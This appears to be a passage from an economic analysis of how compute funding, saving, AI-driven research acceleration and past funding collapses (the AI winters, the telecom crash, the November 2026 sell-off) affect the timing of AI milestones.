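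Some of the difference may come from measurement. When METR revised its tasks in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although most of the models were the same. Most of the human completion times in the newest task set are estimates. METR (2026) also found that fitting other reasonable curves lowers recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raises their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

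AI may also be much further from completing month-long projects in ordinary work than METR's tasks suggest. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR-style estimates with data on the tasks that employees at OpenAI and Google give their models. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as that inside Google. Faisal gives the internal horizons as 16 minutes and 9 minutes. These may be too short, because employees may have set some tasks that no model could complete. But if Naam is roughly right, AI is still years from completing month-long projects inside companies, and a slowdown in computing after 2028 could add a long delay.

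The forecast's near-term dates were therefore wrong, but its main prediction was not tested in 2026 because computing has not yet slowed down.

### One-off cuts and slower growth

The effect of a funding cut depends on whether it reduces the amount of computing once or slows its growth. A developer that cancels one data center but keeps its later plans has a one-time loss, whereas computing grows more slowly if investors stop letting budgets rise as quickly as before.

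Suppose research compute grows fourfold a year and then falls by half, after which it grows fourfold a year again. From then on, a lab always has the computing it would otherwise have had six months earlier, because that is how long one doubling takes. Each milestone arrives about six months late, whether it was two years away or ten. The general formula is

*delay in years = ln(old level ÷ new level) ÷ ln(yearly growth factor)*

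where *ln* is the natural logarithm. The table gives the delay for cuts of different sizes.

| One-off fall in research compute | Growing 2-fold a year | Growing 3-fold a year | Growing 4-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.8 months | 1.2 months | 0.9 months |
| 25% | 5 months | 3.1 months | 2.5 months |
| 50% | 12 months | 7.6 months | 6 months |
| 75% | 24 months | 15 months | 12 months |

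A funding cut delays progress less when compute grows quickly, because the lab regains the lost compute sooner. The delay also grows over time. When research compute halves, training runs shrink at once, but the lab keeps the algorithms it has already discovered. With *λ ÷ β* at 0.95, the delay starts at about three months and approaches six as running fewer experiments slows the discovery of new algorithms.

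If a lab regains the computing it lost, most of the delay disappears. Suppose a lab loses half its experiments for a year and then returns to its previous growth path. With experimental compute growing fourfold a year, the lab will soon run more experiments in a few months than it missed in that year.

Slower growth delays milestones much more. If computing that was growing fourfold a year starts to grow only twofold, its logarithmic growth rate halves and every remaining wait doubles, so a milestone that was five years away is now ten years away. In general, the remaining wait is multiplied by the old logarithmic growth rate divided by the new one. A drop from fourfold to threefold a year makes each wait 26% longer, so three years become about three years and nine months.

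If a lab spends the same amount every year on rented chips, and chips keep improving by 30% a year, its computing power also grows by 30% a year. An increase that would take three years if computing power grew fourfold a year would then take nearly 16 years.

These figures somewhat overstate the delay for milestones that are close, because algorithmic progress takes time to slow down after growth in computing halves. The law of motion implies that half of that slowdown takes about seven months if *λ* is 1 and about 14 months if *λ* is 0.5. A milestone that was six months away would therefore slip by less than six months.

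### From extra saving to earlier dates

The same formula can show how much a rise in national saving would speed up AI. Suppose Americans save an extra 1% of GDP. The calculation has five steps:

1. US GDP is about $31.5 trillion, so extra saving is about $315 billion a year.
2. If 14% of it reaches AI companies and their infrastructure, they receive about $44 billion.
3. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned about $730 billion of capital expenditure for 2026, so $44 billion adds about 6%.
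4. If prices and the share of computing used for research stay the same, research compute also rises by 6%.
5. If computing triples every year, a 6% increase is worth *ln(1.06) ÷ ln(3)*, or 0.053 years.

Milestones would arrive about 19 days sooner.

The 14% in the second step is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. Extra saving lowers interest rates, and homebuyers respond to lower rates more than frontier labs do, so the true share could be well under 14%. It could be higher if AI companies have profitable projects that lenders are not yet willing to finance. The table varies this share and keeps the other steps the same.

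| Share of extra saving that reaches AI | Extra money for AI | Increase in 2026 capex | Milestones arrive sooner by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $16 billion | 2% | 7 days |
| 14% | $44 billion | 6% | 19 days |
| 30% | $95 billion | 13% | 40 days |
| 50% | $158 billion | 22% | 65 days |
| 100% | $315 billion | 43% | 119 days |

Even if every extra dollar went to AI, milestones would arrive only about four months sooner.

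Most of the other assumptions make the effect look larger than it would be. The calculation assumes that all of the $315 billion adds to the money available in the United States, although lower American interest rates would lead some foreigners to invest elsewhere. It also treats a 6% rise in one year's spending as a 6% rise in all computing, but companies already own chips from earlier years. If computing triples in 2026, that year's purchases make up two-thirds of the year-end total, so the extra money would add only 4% to it, or about 13 days of growth at that rate. Some of the extra money would also go to higher chip prices.

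If AI capital expenditure reaches $1 trillion in 2027, $44 billion of extra saving would add only 4.4%, and that share would shrink every year that AI spending grows faster than GDP. The benefit would also be delayed, because a large data center takes one to three years to build.

Faster growth in computing would make the effect smaller. If computing grows fourfold a year instead of threefold, 6% equals 15 days of growth instead of 19.

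Companies' own decisions can easily have a larger effect than the extra saving. Between January and October 2026, the same four companies raised their spending plans for the year by about 14%. By the same method, that increase brings AI progress forward by about six weeks, more than twice as much as the extra saving does.

### Researchers as a second input

The law of motion treats experimental compute as the only thing that limits algorithmic progress. Labs also need people to think of the experiments. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues replace *E* with a mix of experimental compute and research labor *L*:

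*E^(1−α) × L^α*

They use an estimate of 0.67 for *α*, so a 1% increase in labor improves algorithms about twice as much as a 1% increase in experimental compute. OpenAI's staff was growing 1.6-fold a year. If growth in computing halved and hiring continued at that rate, growth in time horizons would fall by about 45% instead of 50%, and a three-year wait would become about five and a half years instead of six. If OpenAI also slowed its hiring, as it might well do when money was short, the results would be close to the original 50% and six years.

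This mix assumes that a lab can partly make up for missing chips with more people. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) tested that assumption with data from frontier labs and got opposite results from two versions of its model. In the main version, computing and labor are good substitutes, so a lab short of chips could largely protect its research by adding labor. The alternative version accounts for the growing size of experiments on frontier models. It finds that a lab needs computing and labor in nearly fixed proportions, so extra researchers would achieve almost nothing without extra chips. In that case, Whitfill and colleagues' simpler model would be a good approximation.

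The substitution matters much more if AI supplies the labor. Suppose AI tools made a lab's effective research labor grow tenfold in a year, on top of the growth from hiring, while computing still grew fourfold. By the formula in the appendix, time horizons would grow about 1.7 times as fast as before, once algorithms had adjusted.

There is some evidence that AI is speeding up its own development. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic in 2026 and estimated that the capability of its models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. METR guessed that AI's own work accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration at Anthropic, though other causes probably contributed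 in late 2025. Outsiders cannot check that guess because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated how much faster researchers would have to work to double the pace of AI progress. Part of that progress comes from training compute, whose growth had not sped up, so algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast. If labor and experiments matter equally, that takes four to nine times as much labor. Cotra raised the figure to roughly 10 because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. So even on a view that gives AI labor a large role, the supply of experiments holds research back considerably.

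AI labor also changes how the effects of one-off cuts differ from those of slower growth. *Agreements Have a Clock* models the period between AI that can automate coding and AI that outperforms the best human experts in every scientific field. Research on the later systems is ten times as fast for the same amount of computing power. If computing power grows fourfold a year, the period lasts about 18 months, and the second half of the progress happens in the last three.

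If computing fell by half at the start of that period and then grew as before, the model's equations imply a delay of about four months, close to the six in the simpler model. But if computing's growth rate fell by half, the delay would be about four and a half months, compared with 18 in the simpler model. This delay is shorter because computing has less time to fall behind and AI's own contribution produces most of the acceleration. The claim that slower growth doubles every wait therefore depends on computing remaining the main constraint on research.

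### Whether computing caused the progress

The model's assumption that *γ* is the same at every level of capability is also uncertain. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long were nearly equally hard for AI. Increasing the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. An AI system passing through the easier range would seem to gain a lot from a little extra computing. Two families of models are too few to show whether this distorted the estimate of *γ*.

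The other is the assumption that better algorithms and more training compute are interchangeable, so only their product matters. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cites evidence that algorithms have improved faster for the largest models than for small ones. If so, a lab that could not afford large training runs would also lose part of the benefit of its algorithms, and a cut in computing would slow progress more than the model implies.

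A more basic problem is that spending, staff, training data and the number of experienced researchers at the frontier labs all grew quickly along with compute between 2018 and 2025. If time horizons had depended mostly on one of these instead, a chart of time horizons against compute would look much the same. Comparing models within a family removes most of these other causes, but it only isolates the effect of training compute. Nobody has yet isolated the effect of experimental compute on algorithms in the same way.

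The causes are also hard to separate because they influence one another. Better models attract money, which buys more computing, so some of the correlation exists because capability increases computing. A more convincing test would compare labs whose computing grew at different rates for reasons unrelated to the quality of their research, such as a delayed power connection or a supplier's failure to deliver chips. If the labs with slower growth fell behind by about as much as the formula predicts, computing would be the likely cause. If they kept up, the delays calculated here would be too long.

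## When AI pays for and carries out its own research

AI labs have raised much of the money for their computing from outside investors. They could come to depend less on that money if better models earned enough revenue to fund their successors, or if AI did so much of the research that progress continued with less additional funding.

### Paying for research out of revenue

A lab that sells a better model can spend the extra revenue on computing power to train the next one. The lab can stop relying on investors this way only if its revenue grows faster than its costs. The table shows a lab that starts with $50 billion of revenue and $70 billion of costs, with costs growing 2.5-fold a year.

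| Year | Costs | Revenue growing 3-fold | Outside money needed | Revenue growing 2-fold | Outside money needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $70 billion | $50 billion | $20 billion | $50 billion | $20 billion |
| 2 | $175 billion | $150 billion | $25 billion | $100 billion | $75 billion |
| 3 | $438 billion | $450 billion | None | $200 billion | $238 billion |

On an Epoch AI podcast in 2025, Jaime Sevilla and Yafah Edelman thought AI companies could plausibly double their revenue every year until 2030, but that tripling it every year would be very hard to keep up. Revenue has grown much faster so far. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the writer Benjamin Todd calculated that the revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, then at an eightfold yearly pace in early 2026.

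Part of this acceleration came from Anthropic's growing share of combined revenue. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so combined growth would have risen even if neither company had sped up. Anthropic's growth of 47% in the third quarter is equivalent to 4.7-fold a year, only a little faster than the fourfold yearly growth in its spending on computing.

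Revenue also replaces less outside saving than it seems to. A lab may rent a data center entirely from sales, but the owner had to raise the full cost of the data center before receiving any rent. Profit that a lab spends on research is still saving, but the lab decides where it goes. Funding research from revenue also exposes it to competition from cheap open models, which, as Todd notes, can hold prices below what a model is worth to its users.

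### The GATE model

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) models the feedback loop between AI investment and output across the world economy, using three modules. The first turns spending on AI into effective compute, the second turns effective compute into automated work, and the third turns work into output, part of which is reinvested in AI.

In GATE, effective compute includes all the computing available for AI, even the part that serves users, adjusted for the quality of algorithms. Its growth rate is

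*growth of effective compute = growth of software efficiency + new chips ÷ existing chips − δ*

Chips are measured here by their computing power, and a share *δ* of around 30% wears out or becomes obsolete each year. Unlike better hardware, which improves only new purchases, better software also improves every chip already installed. Research spending raises the efficiency of both software and hardware. The equations for these gains have the same form as the one Whitfill and colleagues used for algorithms, with dollars in place of experimental compute.

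Expanding quickly costs extra. If a year's purchases equal *x* times the existing stock, the average price of a unit of computing is multiplied by

*((1 + a × x)^χ − 1) ÷ (χ × a × x)*

*a* and *χ* determine how severe the bottlenecks are, and Epoch AI considers values of *χ* above 2. With *χ* at 3 and *a* at 1, each unit costs 1.3 times the basic price when replacing a 30% loss, and 4.3 times the basic price when adding twice the existing stock. The world's AI computing capacity roughly tripled in 2025 without a comparable price increase, so *a* is probably well below 1.

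The second module links computing to the share of work tasks that AI can do. Suppose AI does 10% of tasks now and would need 100,000 times as much effective compute in training to do all of them. In GATE, the share rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute, so each tenfold increase automates another 18% of tasks. An AI model can also make up for some missing training by computing for longer on each task. At one plausible setting, 100 times as much inference compute replaces ten times as much training compute.

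The third module combines people, AI workers and ordinary capital to produce goods and services. People limit output as long as some tasks need them. If AI did 90% of tasks for free but every product still required the other 10%, moving everyone to those tasks could raise output at most tenfold. Once AI does every task, buying chips adds labor just as hiring workers does, and output can grow as fast as the economy can build chips, until land, energy or heat limits it.

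A single imaginary planner decides how much output to consume and how much to save and invest in ordinary capital, chips, and research on better chips and software. The planner chooses the split that makes the typical household best off over time. A household that will soon be rich gains little from saving, as in the Euler equation, but chips that will do the work of people offer a very high return, which encourages saving.

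In the default run, the planner also knows in advance how much computing power automation will require. Suppose full automation would double the world's output of roughly $115 trillion a year. Bringing automation forward by one year would then be worth about $115 trillion, before any discount for the wait. A planner who was sure of this would give up $10 trillion of consumption to do it, which is almost 14 times what Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to invest in 2026. GATE's default assumptions therefore favor investing far more than companies do, and years before the revenue arrives.

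Much of this result depends on the planner knowing how much compute full automation needs. A real investor doesn't know whether it needs 100,000 times today's compute or 10 million times, and the higher figure would mean two more tenfold increases before the full payoff. The planner also counts benefits that go to everyone, whereas a company counts only its own profit. GATE has optional settings to address both problems, and Epoch AI expects either setting to reduce investment.

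GATE also treats computing as the main limit on what AI can do and leaves out shortages of training data. Because the planner both saves and invests, no lender has to be persuaded and no lab can run out of cash. The model is therefore a better guide to how much AI investment might be worth than to how much savers will provide.

### The condition for software-only acceleration

In the second loop, AI does the research. Software-only acceleration would occur if better algorithms sped up the search for even better ones enough that progress accelerated on a fixed set of chips.

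The condition comes from the equation for algorithmic progress, with total research effort *R* in place of experimental compute:

*growth rate of A = k × R^λ ÷ A^β*

Suppose AI does all the research. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run about twice as many AI researchers, so *R* grows in proportion to *A*. The equation becomes

*growth rate of A = k × A^(λ − β)*

Progress accelerates if *λ ÷ β*, the returns to research effort, is above 1. This ratio is the number of times algorithms double in efficiency, in the long run, for each doubling of effort. The table shows one case above 1 and one below. In both, the first doubling takes a year.

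| Doubling of algorithmic efficiency | λ = 1, β = 0.5 (ratio 2) | λ = 0.5, β = 1 (ratio 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 8.5 months | 17 months |
| Third | 6 months | 24 months |
| Fourth | 4.2 months | 34 months |
| Fifth | 3 months | 48 months |
| Total | 34 months | 135 months |

With a ratio of 2, a lab could stop buying chips and still progress faster each year. With a ratio of 0.5, its progress would gradually slow without new funding, even though AI did all the research.

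This kind of acceleration could not last forever, because there is a limit to how efficient algorithms can become. GATE accounts for this by slowing growth as software approaches that limit. For example, if algorithms could become at most 10,000 times as efficient, growth after a 100-fold improvement would be half as fast as it would be without a limit.

### Why scarce experiments could block it

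AI researchers would still have to test their ideas, and the number of large experiments depends on the number of chips. Suppose research effort mixes experimental compute *E* and labor *L*, as in the appendix by Whitfill and colleagues:

*R = E^(1−α) × L^α*

If *E* is fixed and only labor grows with *A*, acceleration requires

*α × λ ÷ β > 1*

If labor and experiments matter equally, *α* is 0.5 and the ratio has to exceed 2. The faster case in the table would then be exactly at the threshold, with every doubling taking a year. If *α* is 0.67, the ratio has to exceed 1.5. The estimate of 0.95 for OpenAI is below both thresholds, but it comes from a period when people did the research, and AI researchers might get more from each experiment.

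Falling below the threshold would not make AI researchers useless. If a lab kept adding chips, it could run more experiments and more AI researchers at once. Once algorithms had adjusted, their growth rate would be

*growth rate of A = (λ ÷ β) ÷ (1 − α × λ ÷ β) × growth rate of research compute*

With a ratio of 0.95 and *α* at 0.5, algorithms would improve 1.8 times as fast as research compute grew, compared with 0.95 times in the simpler model without AI labor. Halving the growth of compute would still halve the rate at which algorithms improve. In this middle case, AI makes each dollar of research funding more productive, but the funding is still needed.

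Labs could also get around the shortage by choosing experiments better. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested this skill on eight open-ended AI research tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a fixed coding agent ran them. The model used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts.

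A lab that got the same gain in all its experiments would in effect have 2.3 times as much experimental compute, equivalent to about seven months of growth if compute quadruples every year. Jaffe and Sherburn also found that this efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. At that rate it would rise 16-fold in a year, far more than any lab could add by buying chips.

The result weakens the case that experiments will block acceleration, but eight tasks are a small sample. Researchers can answer some questions about frontier models only by training a large model, however well they choose their experiments. The recruited experts may also have been less efficient than a lab's own staff, who know what their colleagues have already tried.

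### The acceleration at Anthropic

CSET's *When AI Builds AI* describes a July 2025 workshop where some participants' views reflected a wider disagreement over whether AI's growing role in research was a sign that full automation was coming or a mundane extension of existing software tools. The best evidence since then comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic.

METR's main estimate is that the capabilities of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The estimate uses Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores and compares the past year with the period from March 2024. According to Bot Mutiny, other ways of analyzing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure for all developers together is lower, at 1.4, which could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

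Much of the acceleration is visible only inside AI companies. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) acknowledges that someone who looked only at released models could see steady progress with a single jump at Claude Mythos. Anthropic's unreleased models make that interpretation much harder to defend.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. If METR is right, progress at Anthropic stopped being proportional to computing, at least for a year. But training is only one use of a lab's computing. AI systems that do research also run on chips, so automating research moves costs from wages to computing. This could leave a lab needing more outside money, even as it gets more progress for each dollar.

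Cotra cites informal estimates by Anthropic employees that internal models make them about 12 times as productive. This is close to the tenfold gain that Cotra thought would be needed to double overall progress. But people are poor judges of how much AI raises their productivity. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic staff survey gave little evidence about overall risk, because of its sample size, its framing and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers.

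Faster coding also speeds up research less than one might expect because, as Thomas Kwa has argued, the rest of a researcher's work limits the gain. If a researcher spends half the week coding and AI makes the coding 20 times as fast, the researcher's work as a whole becomes only 1.9 times as fast. The researcher would gain more from AI that could also choose experiments and interpret results.

### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

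The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, turned estimates of coding speed into a date. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, asked in August when AI would reach the level of an "automated coder," at which the leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. They define coding uplift *u* as the factor by which AI speeds up engineers, and assume that *u − 1* grows exponentially:

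*months remaining = doubling time × log₂((required u − 1) ÷ (current u − 1))*

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20, and a doubling time of five months for the gain (the uplift minus 1). The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

The date depends heavily on the current uplift. An earlier METR experiment measured an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4 in April. An uplift of 1.2 would move the date to about May 2029, and one of 4 to September 2027.

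The project also tried using AI companies' revenue to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder would need. A third method used METR's time horizons. All three gave similar dates, which Lifland and colleagues found somewhat encouraging. Revenue is useful evidence because customers pay for work they find useful, even when it looks nothing like a benchmark task. But it also depends on prices, marketing and how quickly businesses adopt new tools, so it is a rough measure of whether AI can replace a lab's engineers.

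After weighing the methods and other evidence, Kokotajlo gave a median date of November 2027 for the automated coder, Halstead gave January 2029 and Lifland gave January 2030. Lifland's 90th percentile was 2070.

METR's assessment led Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) to change their forecasts within three months. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they calculated that AI had sped up progress at Anthropic 1.7-fold, which is what METR's figures imply if AI caused 80% of the extra 0.9. In August, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of so large an effect by November at less than 4%.

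All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. A lab with such a system would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Extending the recent pace of progress in a straight line gave dates between July and September 2027, while extending staff reports of uplift gave mid-2028. When the project kept only the runs of its full model that matched a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026, the median was February 2027. The median moved later when the runs also had to match a smaller speed-up in May.

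These methods agree partly because they share evidence. Several rely on Anthropic's own reports, and the biggest reason for the change was METR's heavily redacted assessment.

If the new forecasts are right, a change in saving today would hardly affect when the first superhuman AI researcher arrives. Construction takes so long that labs already have, or have ordered, most of the computing they would use in 2027. But the forecasts assume that labs go about as fast as they can, so they are of little use for predicting what happens to a lab that has run out of money. The project still treats computing as important. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) expected progress to slow as training compute and staff grew more slowly, before taking automated research into account. In August the group changed its model so that a lab has to train a new system before it benefits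 from better algorithms, which makes a very fast acceleration less likely.

### Google's two accounts

By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development at Google DeepMind. AI had automated some parts of the work, but people remained involved. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, yet about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Google's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and Google attributed Gemini 4 Argon's above-trend score to more computing and organizational investment.

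Funding would matter a great deal to a lab in this position, because its best recent result came partly from buying more computing power, and its engineers' faster coding had not yet visibly sped up its research overall.

Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the lab, gave a different impression a month later. He said in an interview that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, was a major factor in recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). According to Radar Digital, AI agents already control part of the computing that Google uses to develop the next Gemini models.

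Both accounts could be true. AI may have become much more useful after the October assessment, or it may have sped up many steps while others still limited overall progress. The October finding deserves more weight because it is based on a measured trend and a formal review, whereas an executive has commercial reasons to describe progress as fast. But it covers only one company, and the gap between Google and Anthropic could come as much from how they use AI as from how they measure progress.

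### Longer estimates

Some researchers expect the dependence on new computing to last much longer. In a November debate published by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median estimate of 2040 for full automation.

On that timetable, savers still have to finance nearly all the computing that labs will use. Suppose research compute grows by 50% a year until 2040, with chips improving by 30% a year and spending rising by about 15%. If spending rose by only 8% a year, computing would grow by about 40% a year. Under the proportional link between computing and progress, the wait for any milestone would be about 20% longer. This would delay a milestone expected in 2040 by nearly three years and one expected in late 2027 by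 less than three months.

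## What happens when funding falls

Funders have cut back on AI twice, in the mid-1970s and the late 1980s, periods researchers call AI winters. Governments paid for much of the work then, and the sums were tiny by today's standards. The telecom crash after 2000 is closer in scale to what could happen now.

### The cuts of the 1970s

In 1972 Britain's Science Research Council, the main funder of the country's academic AI research, asked the applied mathematician James Lighthill to review the field. In *Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey* (1973), Lighthill approved of work on automation and on computer models of the brain, but not of the robots and general problem-solving programs that were supposed to connect the two. His main technical objection was the "combinatorial explosion." A robot with ten options at each step has 100,000 possible five-step plans and 10 billion possible ten-step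 plans, so methods that worked on toy problems failed on real ones.

The council stopped funding AI research at all but a few universities. Groups at Edinburgh, Sussex and Essex carried on, but Edinburgh lost the funding for its robotics project, one of the most advanced in the world. Most accounts name the affected groups but give no total for the cut. The historian Jon Agar found that the council had steered Lighthill before he wrote his report, so the report may have justified the decision to cut funding as much as it caused it.

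The U.S. Congress required in 1969 that the military fund only research with a direct military purpose. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, became less willing to fund open-ended work. In the mid-1970s it declined to continue a speech recognition program that, by some accounts, had paid Carnegie Mellon University about $3 million a year. The university's best system had met the goal of recognizing about 1,000 words, but only in sentences that followed a restricted grammar.

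Narrower projects continued. At Stanford, researchers built MYCIN, which recommended antibiotics by applying several hundred rules they had collected from doctors. Researchers in Edinburgh helped develop Prolog, a programming language based on logic. Both lines of work contributed to the next boom. In 1983 British ministers, worried about a similar program in Japan, began funding the field again through the Alvey program, which put about £350 million of public and company money into advanced computing.

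### The collapse of expert systems

Programs like MYCIN, called expert systems, became a business in the 1980s. The computer maker DEC used one to check that customers' orders included all the necessary parts, and by 1986 the program was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. Other companies set up AI departments and bought Lisp machines, computers designed to run Lisp, the language in which most AI programs were written.

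The market for Lisp machines, worth about half a billion dollars, collapsed in 1987, when cheaper general-purpose computers could run the same software. Expert systems also disappointed many buyers, because staff had to rewrite rules whenever products changed and the systems could give absurd advice in cases nobody had foreseen. By the end of 1993, more than 300 AI companies had closed, gone bankrupt or been acquired, according to H. P. Newquist's history *The Brain Makers* (1994).

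DARPA reduced its AI funding at about the same time. Its Strategic Computing Initiative spent around $1 billion over ten years on chips, computers and AI. Jacob Schwartz, who took over the agency's computing office in 1987, considered expert systems little more than clever programming and made deep cuts to AI funding in favor of other computing research.

The work that led to today's AI survived because it did not depend on expert systems. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published an influential method for training neural networks in 1986, and three years later Yann LeCun used it at Bell Labs to read handwritten digits. IBM researchers built translation systems that used statistics instead of rules. Telephone and computer companies paid for much of this research, often without calling it AI.

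### Whether the cuts slowed progress

In both cases, disappointment came before the cuts. Programs could not handle large problems, and customers had found expert systems costly to maintain before the companies selling them failed. Weak progress therefore explains most of the lost funding.

The cuts could still have slowed later research. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated in 1998 that the computing power available to a typical AI program had stayed near one million instructions per second from the 1960s until about 1990. Computers became far cheaper in those years, but researchers mostly got their own smaller machines rather than more powerful ones. With more money, they could have run larger programs sooner.

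By a rough calculation, a budget ten times as large could bring an advance in AI forward by at most five to seven years. That is how much earlier it would buy the same computing power if computing power per dollar doubles every 18 to 24 months. In 2012 Hinton and two students used two video-game graphics cards to train the neural network that began the current boom. A richer laboratory might have afforded that much computing power in about 2006, but the collection of labeled photographs used for training did not exist until 2009.

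Video game players paid for the development of the graphics cards later used to train AI models, and the training photographs came from the web. Two of the field's main inputs, hardware and data, therefore improved through both AI winters without AI funding. AI companies are now the main customers for the most advanced chips, so a third winter would also slow hardware improvement.

### The telecom crash

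In the late 1990s, companies raced to lay fiber-optic cable because nearly everyone believed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing about tenfold a year. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko noticed at the time that traffic was only doubling each year, as he recalls in Transformer's *What happens when the AI bubble bursts?*. After two years, a network built for 100 times the initial traffic would have carried only four times as much, and traffic would have needed another 4.6 years to fill it.

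American telecom companies cut their capital spending by about half between 2000 and 2003. WorldCom, which had also falsified its accounts, went bankrupt in 2002 with more than $100 billion of reported assets. Even the cable companies that survived lost 90% or more of their peak value. Global Crossing spent over $10 billion on a worldwide network before it went bankrupt, and an investor from Singapore then bought 61.5% of the company for $250 million.

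Research spending fell much less than construction spending. American companies' R&D fell by about 4% in 2002 and soon recovered, though telecom laboratories did worse than average. LeCun and Vladimir Vapnik, two leading researchers in machine learning, left AT&T's laboratory around that time. The slump also reduced the supply of future researchers. According to the Computing Research Association, the number of students starting computer science majors at American research universities fell by half between 2000 and 2006.

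Croucher (2026) points out in *The AI crash is what the revolution needs* that demand eventually caught up with the fiber networks, but many of the companies that had built them were gone by then. British railway investors also lost heavily in the 1840s, but Odlyzko found that hardly any of their lines went unused.

### Why chips make a poorer legacy than fiber

Much of the cost of a fiber cable is in digging trenches and laying ducts, which last for decades. Technical progress also made the buried fiber more valuable, because better equipment at each end let the same strand carry more data. Progress makes existing chips less valuable, because newer chips do the same work with less electricity. Chip owners therefore can't wait years for demand to catch up.

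The investor Harris Kupperman calculated that the AI industry would need $160 billion a year for at least a decade to break even on its 2025 capital spending. Two months later he doubled the figure to account for how quickly data centers become obsolete.

Shane Greenstein of Harvard Business School told the publication Transformer that AI data centers might last only three to five years and would be hard to reuse, because their chips do little besides mathematics and many sites are far from users. Distance is probably less of a problem than he suggests. One reader replied that a signal takes about 51 milliseconds to travel from San Francisco to New Orleans and back, while ChatGPT took around 530 milliseconds to start answering. A remote training site could therefore serve most chatbot users.

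Some of the investment would also last. The building and its power supply make up nearly a third of the cost of Van Nieuwerburgh's campus, and a later owner could install new chips there. However, Carlotta Perez, an economist at University College London who studies technological revolutions, compares AI data centers to very expensive steel plants rather than railways. She argues that data centers add production capacity, whereas a railway or the internet opens markets to everyone who connects to it.

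### The sell-off of November 2026

AI shares fell steeply in November 2026. Early in the month the S&P 500 dropped 4.4% after midterm voters backed limits on data centers (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*). The Nasdaq later fell 10% in its worst week since 2020. One cause was a scandal at Nvidia, whose chief executive, Jensen Huang, left and then returned within weeks. By November 25 Nvidia had lost more than $2 trillion of market value since October, although new figures showed the US economy growing at 4.3% a year (Bomey, 2026, *The economy is hot, but stocks are not*).

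A loss of credit does more immediate harm than a fall in share prices, because it can stop a half-finished data center. Lenders had become choosier before the sell-off, but they did not withdraw altogether. Parekh reports that new AI debt worldwide fell from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September. But Moltzen (2026), in *The $50 Billion Week and the Buildout's Debt Challenge*, reports that between October 29 and November 5, four companies raised $50 billion and another €15 billion.

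A credit crisis would probably do more damage than the telecom crash did, because more money is involved. Parekh puts peak investment at 3.6% of US GDP for AI, compared with 1.1% for the internet and telecom. In *AI's financial engineering could turn a tech bust into a credit crisis*, Schmedders (2026) warns that different deals depend on the same customer. The historian Margaret O'Mara told Transformer that the industry's interlocking investments reminded her of the railroad boom before the panic of 1873.

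### Which borrowers would fail first

The most exposed companies are "neoclouds" such as CoreWeave, which borrow to buy chips, rent them out and have no older business to fall back on. About 96% of CoreWeave's debt carries interest of around 7%, because most of its contracted customers have excellent credit. Buyers of its ordinary bonds wanted 15% to 16% by early November (Rike and Buchanan, 2026, *The Perilous State of the AI Trade*). If chips lose 25% of their value a year, a company that borrows at 7% has to earn 32 cents a year on each dollar of chips, and one that borrows at 16% has to earn 41 cents. At the higher rate, a neocloud may be unable to expand even if its existing customers pay on time.

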